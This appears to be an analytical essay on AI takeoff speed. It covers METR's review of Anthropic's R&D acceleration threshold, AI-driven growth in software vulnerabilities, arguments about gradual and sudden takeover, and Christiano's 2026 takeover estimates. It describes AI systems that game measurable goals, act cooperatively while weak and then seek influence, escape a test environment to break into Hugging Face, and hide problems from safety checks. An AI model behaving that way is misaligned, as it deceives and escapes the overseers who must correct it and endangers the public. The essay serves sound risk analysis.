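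The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

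METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and the policy together and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

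Nobody disputes that Anthropic's progress has been somewhere near twofold acceleration, and most of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of measuring it. METR's estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If estimates always had the same relative margins, the interval would include two for any central estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5. A company whose acceleration grew from 1.4 to 2.5 over a year could not say with confidence at any point that year whether it was above or below twofold. Forecasts did not help narrow this down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, as Mowshowitz notes, and six weeks before METR's assessment Anthropic had published a figure of at least 1.5.

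People who agree on the data can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because its wording is ambiguous. METR compared recent progress with the average for March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had moved faster than that average for a sustained part of the period, or if AI was already helping towards the end of it, the policy would require a different baseline and the ratio would change. People could also disagree about attribution. If overall progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, some could say that Anthropic has crossed the threshold because AI is the main cause, while others could say that AI alone has produced only a 1.8-fold speedup, which is not enough.

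### Full automation of tasks without a jump

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing measurements of how much of its research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. One chart sorts research and development tasks by how far AI has automated them. The share of tasks at the fourth level was rising towards 100%, while the share at the fifth was still zero.

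Several forecasters extended these lines to estimate when AI would take over the research. Narayanan argued in a note that month that the chart does not show that Anthropic is near an intelligence explosion. He said people who think it does are conflating several different things. A person can delegate a task to AI without AI fully automating it, and AI can automate every task on a list without automating the process they belong to. Automating the process need not speed up progress, and faster progress need not sustain itself.

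His main evidence is again software engineering, where people remained the bottleneck after AI took over most of the coding. He expects the same as the chart's fourth level approaches 100%, without a sudden change. He also doubts that reaching the fifth level would cause a sudden change, since he takes that level to mean that AI handles individual tasks without help. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to write it down as a task, they can give it to AI. They are left with the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential, such as noticing that a result is not worth following up. People would therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI did every listed task.

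Narayanan adds that researchers can become more productive while their field slows down. If everyone uses the same few models, their ideas may become more alike, and this would be hard to notice because the value of research is often clear only years later. He thinks companies may end up pursuing output instead of progress because output is what they can count.

METR's assessment, published about two months later, is evidence against one part of this. If it is right, AI has already made progress at Anthropic much faster, so the bottleneck between tasks has not prevented acceleration there, although it seemed to in ordinary software companies. An AI laboratory may be better able to turn extra code into results, because its researchers can run experiments without waiting for customers or lawyers. But METR measured progress by test scores on well-specified tasks, and Narayanan distrusts countable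 output of that kind.

The assessment is closer to Narayanan's view that there is no jump. Progress sped up while no tasks were at the fifth level, so the acceleration did not require full automation. METR made the same point in May. Whether a jump still comes at the end depends on how much work lies between the tasks, because that work limits the uplift for as long as people have to do it. If AI learned to do that work too, the limit would disappear. Narayanan thinks people could lose control at that point, and that regulators should focus on such a closed loop.

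His prediction is easier to check than most in this dispute because, if he is right, Anthropic's index should show no new break as the fourth level on its chart nears 100%. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its internal data, so they could compare the two lines over time.

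## When danger comes on a gradual path

Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace before AI had fully automated any of its research tasks. Danger could also begin partway through a gradual rise in AI's abilities, at a point that depends on the kind of harm. Thieves might need an AI with only one good skill, while an AI trying to seize a government would need several. People could slowly become unnecessary to the economy even if no AI intended it.

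### Harms that need only one ability

To break into a company's computers, attackers need a flaw in its software and a program that exploits it, not an AI that can run a factory or do AI research. If danger can begin long before full automation, it should appear early in software security, where AI became very useful in 2026.

CVE is a public catalogue where researchers and software companies record the security flaws they find. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 47,801 new records in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the security firm VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

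| Month of 2026 | Flaws recorded |
|---|---|
| January | 4,275 |
| March | 5,923 |
| May | 6,824 |
| July | 9,756 |
| September | 14,922 |
| November | 17,223 |

The rise in catalogued flaws looks steep but gradual. Epoch AI describes a large jump around 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find flaws by itself. But the catalogue gained slightly fewer flaws in April than in March, and its biggest monthly gains came between June and October. The yearly total had grown by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, the fourfold rise that took ten months would have taken about six years. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of about five years, which is too small to count.

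Part of the rise in CVEs comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that GitHub and VulnCheck had both expanded their cataloguing and added old records. The catalogue passed 66,000 in September, so the forecast was much too low even with these changes included.

The number of newly exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of the year. That was 1.4% of the number of flaws recorded in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more dangerous than the rest. Garrity concludes that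 AI's effect has been "real but modest" and that people have exaggerated it.

Even if the exploited share stayed steady, harm would still grow with the catalogue. The catalogue gained about 71,000 flaws from July to November. If attackers exploited 1.4% of those, they would exploit about 200 flaws a month, compared with 82 a month in the first half of the year. For harm to stay constant while the catalogue grows, the exploited share has to keep falling.

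Google's figures are less reassuring than VulnCheck's. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google counted 18 exploited flaws a month on average from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025. Google counts far fewer cases than VulnCheck, so a few dozen extra attacks change its total by a large percentage. Google expected discoveries and attacks to keep growing in the near future.

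Attackers also seem to be getting faster. By Garrity's count, the median time between the publication of a flaw and evidence that someone had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, who says that attackers' average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24. The two sets of figures must measure quite different things.

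A smooth fall of this kind can create a threshold for the people defending a network. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now recommends installing the most urgent fixes within as little as three days. An organisation that always took three days would finish at about the same time as attackers who needed three days, but two days after attackers who needed one. It would lose most of its protection as the attackers' time fell below three days, even if that time fell by only an hour a week.

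Attacks didn't rise as fast as discoveries, partly because defenders made many of the discoveries and could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. An AI that only finds flaws also speeds up just one stage of a crime. A thief still has to choose a victim, get in, avoid detection and turn the stolen goods into money. Attacks may rise later as AI improves at these other stages.

Attackers have started to use AI for more than finding flaws. In 2026 Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a program that attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Google believed AI had helped to develop it. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

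None of this is an irreversible catastrophe, and a third of the flaws in Garrity's count were in software for publishing websites. But AI is already changing one kind of harm while it still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so harm in general does not require near-complete automation.

### Danger before the economy changes

Christiano's doubling test judges takeoff by economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argued that growth is a poor guide to what people should care about most, the point of no return. Advances in AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but after different delays. The two may also depend on different abilities, so he saw little reason to expect them to happen together.

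Suppose AI capable of transforming the economy appears in year 0, but companies need six years to build the factories and reorganise their work. AI capable of taking over a government appears in year 3 and needs one year to succeed. The takeover is complete in year 4, two years before growth picks up. If the dangerous AI had appeared in year 6 instead, people would have had a year's warning, because growth would have picked up a year before the takeover was complete.

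Kokotajlo had several reasons to think that a takeover might need less time. One was that an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the secret strategist of a political faction, whereas an AI that replaces millions of workers has to be cheaper than they are. Another was that faster growth requires new products, robots and factories, while conquest can be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

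At first, the AI might only need to neutralise the people who could stop it, rather than conquer anything. Kokotajlo thought this might be easy if they were a small group whom officials already ignored. For example, if developers had used a faulty safety method to build the AI, it would only have to help convince officials that the method had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already.

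He also cited the history of European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Many peoples had passed the point of no return long before anyone could have seen it in figures for world output.

The European conquests show that power can shift without unusual economic growth. They are weaker evidence that AI would shift power quickly, because they took centuries and the conquerors had their own ships, soldiers and farms. Cortés also had thousands of local allies. An AI would begin on computers that other people own and can switch off. Kokotajlo did not think his arguments were conclusive, and accepted that a point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years after it.

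His objection to the doubling test is more convincing, because the test can be wrong in both directions. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opposition. World output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though the dangerous system arrived suddenly.

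In the other scenario, people have used profitable AI for years and have seen plenty of small failures. Adoption lags so far behind that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. This would count as fast under the definition, although everyone had been worried for years. Kokotajlo preferred to ask more directly about the period before the first possible point of no return. He asked whether there had been smaller failures to learn from, whether people were alarmed, and whether several projects shared the lead with systems different enough that one flaw would not affect them all.

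### Research that the public does not see

AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research before other people's work. They don't need a licence, as they would to practise medicine, or a customer's permission. They know the job well, and they gain from doing it faster. Each training run also tends to cost more than the last, while the effort of integrating AI into the research stays roughly the same, so at some point it becomes worthwhile to have AI test many more ideas before the company commits to the next run.

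The growth in AI revenue and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggest that the leading companies have been selling AI widely while also using it to speed up research. A company might put other industries first if its AI could earn hundreds of billions of dollars there, and it needs revenue or investors to pay for its chips, but it can still use the AI to speed up research.

If research speeds up first, the public will see less and less of what exists. Suppose a company always uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. If research moved twice as fast, that delay would hide what used to be six months of progress. At ten times the old pace, it would hide two and a half years' worth. Outsiders would fall further behind even if the company's progress were smooth and it released every model on schedule.

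Slow adoption widens the gap, because the work AI does in ordinary offices reflects the abilities of much older systems.

### Danger without any step

Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought AI could take over "without a step change in anything" but that this seemed less likely. She had been collecting reasons to expect a jump near the arrival of AGI and had so far found none very compelling, though she suspected she was missing something because so many thoughtful people expected one.

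A gradual path can account for most of the risk even if a sudden jump would be more dangerous. Suppose a sudden jump has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to a takeover half the time, while a gradual path would lead to one only 10% of the time. The sudden path then contributes 5 percentage points of risk and the gradual path contributes 9, because the gradual path is nine times as likely. These numbers are made up, but anyone who accepts both of Grace's views has to do this calculation before concluding that the danger lies mainly in jumps.

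Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two gradual routes to disaster. The first arises because AI is easier to train towards goals that people can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, for example, so an AI trained to reduce crime might learn to discourage people from reporting it. If AI pursues such goals throughout society, official figures can keep improving while the world gets worse, and people gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening.

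In the second route, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. While they are weak, the best way to gain influence is to be useful, so they behave well and people give them more to do. Eventually society depends on so many of them that it could not recover if they all stopped cooperating at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Capability and deployment both rise gradually, but the final breakdown is abrupt.

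*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a different version, in which no AI needs to seek power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI fills more of these roles, both can neglect people with fewer consequences. People would still have votes and legal rights, but less bargaining power to defend them.

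The losses could reinforce each other. If most income went to the owners of AI, they could pay for lobbying and for AI-made news and entertainment, which could make voters less inclined to tax them. No single decision would look like surrendering control. A company that refused to replace its staff with AI would lose customers to one that replaced them, and a country that slowed its companies down might fall behind its rivals.

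States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because many of them depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway is an exception, since it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Its example suggests that a society could keep people in charge if it protected their rights before it stopped needing their work. But Norway still needs its people to run the country, which might not be true of a society with an AI economy.

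In the weak-link models, people could keep their bargaining power even after their share of the work becomes small. If they do only 5% of the tasks but production can't continue without them, they could still halt it by striking. Their leverage would disappear fairly suddenly when the last essential task was automated. Even before that, it would offer limited protection, because the few people with essential jobs would have to act for everyone else, and employers would have a strong reason to automate those jobs.

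The point of no return is hard to locate on a path like this. Mowshowitz thinks the idea is useful even if people gradually lose the ability to change course. For example, a determined effort to reverse course might have a 90% chance of success in one year, then 70%, 40%, 15% and 5% in the years after. Nobody could name the year in which control was lost, but a government that waited from the second year to the fourth would have cut its chance of success from 70% to 15%.

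### Whether a gradual path is safer

The usual argument for preferring a gradual path is that it gives people warnings and time to respond. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to reconstruct OpenAI's version of this argument. Its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept the conclusion.

There are three main arguments that a slow, continuous takeoff would be safer. Governments would have time to agree on rules once the danger was clear. Safeguards would be able to keep up with small steps in capability, whereas a sudden jump could take AI beyond them. Developers could also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. This method needs continuity even more than slowness, because an AI can't do much to check a system far more capable than itself.

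According to the essay, starting sooner might make the takeoff slower. When it appeared, only a handful of companies were building the most advanced AI, and most of them took the risks seriously, so they might find it easier to coordinate than a larger group would later. There was also less of a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that a new method could take up all at once. If a government banned large training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, the first company to train a model after the ban could make a much bigger leap.

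On this view, it can be worth giving up time now to gain time later, when researchers can study powerful systems directly and politicians have something definite to regulate. One commenter guessed that giving up six months now would gain about three months later, which would be worthwhile if a month during takeoff were more than twice as valuable as a month before it. Another commenter thought it was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the three later months worth thirty earlier ones.

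Other readers objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of a takeoff depends mostly on the technology. One of them imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, the technology forces a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if companies hold back and none if they hurry. In the second, alignment is only tricky and using up spare computing power makes the takeoff smoother, so hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. On average, hurrying raises the chance from 3% to 25%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the 50% figure, which is a guess with hardly any evidence behind it.

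The argument also implies that releasing a powerful model may be safer than holding it back, provided its developer is right that it is safe to release. If the developer keeps the model to itself, other people have no chance to adapt to it, and the change will be more sudden when something similar comes out. But releasing the model also gives it to criminals, so for a skill like hacking, holding it back could easily be safer.

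The safety of a gradual path depends on how much AI improves in the time it takes to correct a mistake. Suppose developers need six months to understand a failure and fix it. If the relevant ability doubles every year, the fix will have to work on systems about 1.4 times as capable as the one that failed. If it doubles every two months, the fix will have to work on systems eight times as capable. Progress is smooth in both cases, but in the second, developers are in much the same position as if AI's abilities had jumped.

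### Warnings that people get used to

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. According to Carrier Management, the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks. OpenAI was running the agents without the usual safeguards because it had meant to keep them in an isolated test environment. Gradualists hoped for this kind of smaller failure, which revealed a dangerous skill and faulty containment before either caused a catastrophe, but such a warning helps only if people respond to it.

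People can also learn the wrong lesson from such an event. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA came to accept damage to the seals in the space shuttle's boosters. The seals had partly failed on several flights without causing an accident, so each new case looked more acceptable than the last, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. If AI companies report a minor escape every few months and nothing terrible follows, officials may come to treat escapes as routine.

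Harmless incidents are some evidence of safety, but often not much. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that each incident has a 5% chance of turning into a disaster or no chance at all. After ten harmless incidents, they should still think there is a 37% chance that the 5% figure is right. And if later systems are more capable, ten incidents with less capable ones are even weaker evidence about the eleventh.

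Software security has the same problem. Garrity had good grounds for writing that attacks had not kept pace with discoveries of vulnerabilities, but also warned that attackers might just be slow to catch up. A reader who remembered only that people had exaggerated the danger would be less prepared if attackers did catch up.

### Safety methods that stop working

Methods that work on today's AI may fail on more capable systems even if progress is continuous. People can check an AI's work as long as they understand the work at least as well as the AI does. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* saw no workable way to evaluate an AI once it was smarter than its evaluators. Behavioural tests also become less reliable as models get better at recognising them.

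Using each generation of AI to oversee the next may help, but later generations could inherit mistakes from earlier ones. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a hidden fault, its successors inherit the fault, and nobody catches or repairs it. After six generations, there is a 26% chance that at least one fault has appeared. This calculation illustrates why checking between generations matters, but it is not an estimate of how likely failure is. People may find a fault through ordinary use if the six generations take six years, but they may not if AI research is so fast that the same six generations take six months.

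Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, shares this worry. Patel (2026) writes in the introduction to an interview, *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano thinks better grading, and stopping models from finding ways to score well without doing the task, will help with the next few generations. But Christiano gives each existing approach, on its own, at most a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under human control. The hope is that AI will work out a better solution while it is rapidly improving itself.

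If so, the transition depends on whether safety research keeps up with capability research. AI might speed up both equally, in which case a faster takeoff would not leave safety further behind. But capability research is easier to check, because a developer can see whether a model scores higher. A safety method that seems to work may only have taught the model to hide the problem. AI has so far made much more progress on work that is easy to check.

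### Fixed thresholds on a slope

Many safety policies require a company to add safeguards or stop once a model reaches a fixed level of ability or research reaches a fixed speed. Such a policy would be easy to design if danger began at a sharp threshold and people knew where it was. But if danger rises gradually, a model just below the policy's threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

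Fixed thresholds can be useful even when danger rises gradually. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 69, but a speed limit of 70 is still more useful than a rule that people should drive sensibly. Everyone knows in advance what the limit requires, and a police officer can tell when someone has broken it. Competing AI companies may likewise find it easier to agree on an imperfect threshold than on a general promise to be careful.

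The harder problem is timing. The company needs time to put safeguards in place, and AI will keep improving while it does so. If an ability doubles every d months and the safeguards take m months to build, work has to begin when the ability is at

1 / 2^(m/d)

of the dangerous level, or earlier.

| Time in which the ability doubles | Where to start, if safeguards take 6 months | Where to start, if they take 12 months |
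|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 71% of the dangerous level | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 3 months | 25% | 6% |

A threshold that was early enough when the company wrote it can become too late if AI progress speeds up, because the company then has less time to prepare safeguards before AI reaches the dangerous level. Security is one safeguard that can take a long time. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's estimate that AI companies would need at least months, and possibly six to twelve, to protect their models and methods from theft. If the dangerous ability doubled every three months, a company that needed a year would have to start when that ability had barely begun to show up in tests.

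Companies could set their thresholds very low, but they would have to pay for safeguards years before most people saw any need for them. They could also watch how fast AI is improving and lower their thresholds when progress speeds up. A threshold for the pace of research, like the disputed one at Anthropic, can be used to decide when to lower the others if the company acts before it is certain of having crossed it.

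Companies also face constant pressure to raise fixed thresholds. When a model lands slightly over the threshold, its makers can truthfully argue that it is hardly more dangerous than the previous one, which caused no trouble. If they raise the threshold, they can make the same argument for the next model. A series of small exceptions that each look reasonable could end with a model far more dangerous than the original threshold was meant to allow.

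Obligations could instead rise with ability, so that a slightly stronger model requires slightly more protection. That removes most of the reward for keeping a model just under a threshold. But it gives companies more to negotiate over, and some safeguards, such as disconnecting a model from the internet, can't be introduced gradually. A sensible policy would probably need a separate set of thresholds for each dangerous ability, since a model can be far below a threshold for general research and already past one for hacking.

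### Christiano's estimates in November 2026

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave numbers in November, after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

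He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers didn't slow down to take precautions. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover within the year given that superintelligence arrives in that time.

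Christiano was more worried about a longer period. Wells (2026) recounts in *Driverless* that he opened a lecture in Toronto that month by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports his estimate as nearly 50% if the companies take no proactive steps.

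A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. He may have given the higher figure of 50% because he expects the danger to grow each year, or only because he was assuming less caution. A constant risk of about 21% a year would also produce 50%, and 21% would fit his description of the first year at full speed.

His main reason is that AI is speeding up its own development, which gradualists have long given as a reason to expect rapid change. Constantin reports that he pointed to METR's finding about Anthropic and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Apart from the dates, the world he describes is remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

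Christiano does not expect the transition to feel smooth. He told Patel that if superintelligence came within a year, many things would go wrong, and people would probably have to slow the process down somehow. He doubts that companies could do this safely now. Somebody could steal a powerful model, or the methods for building it, and carry on while the original developer paused. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

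Christiano therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training methods now, until they can protect those methods. He admits that few people in the industry share this view. Such a pause could create the overhang described above if the supply of chips kept growing. For example, if the companies' computing power doubled during a twelve-month pause, they would have twice as much for experiments and training when they resumed. Christiano favors pausing anyway because he thinks a company without good security may be unable to slow down later, when its AI is more dangerous.
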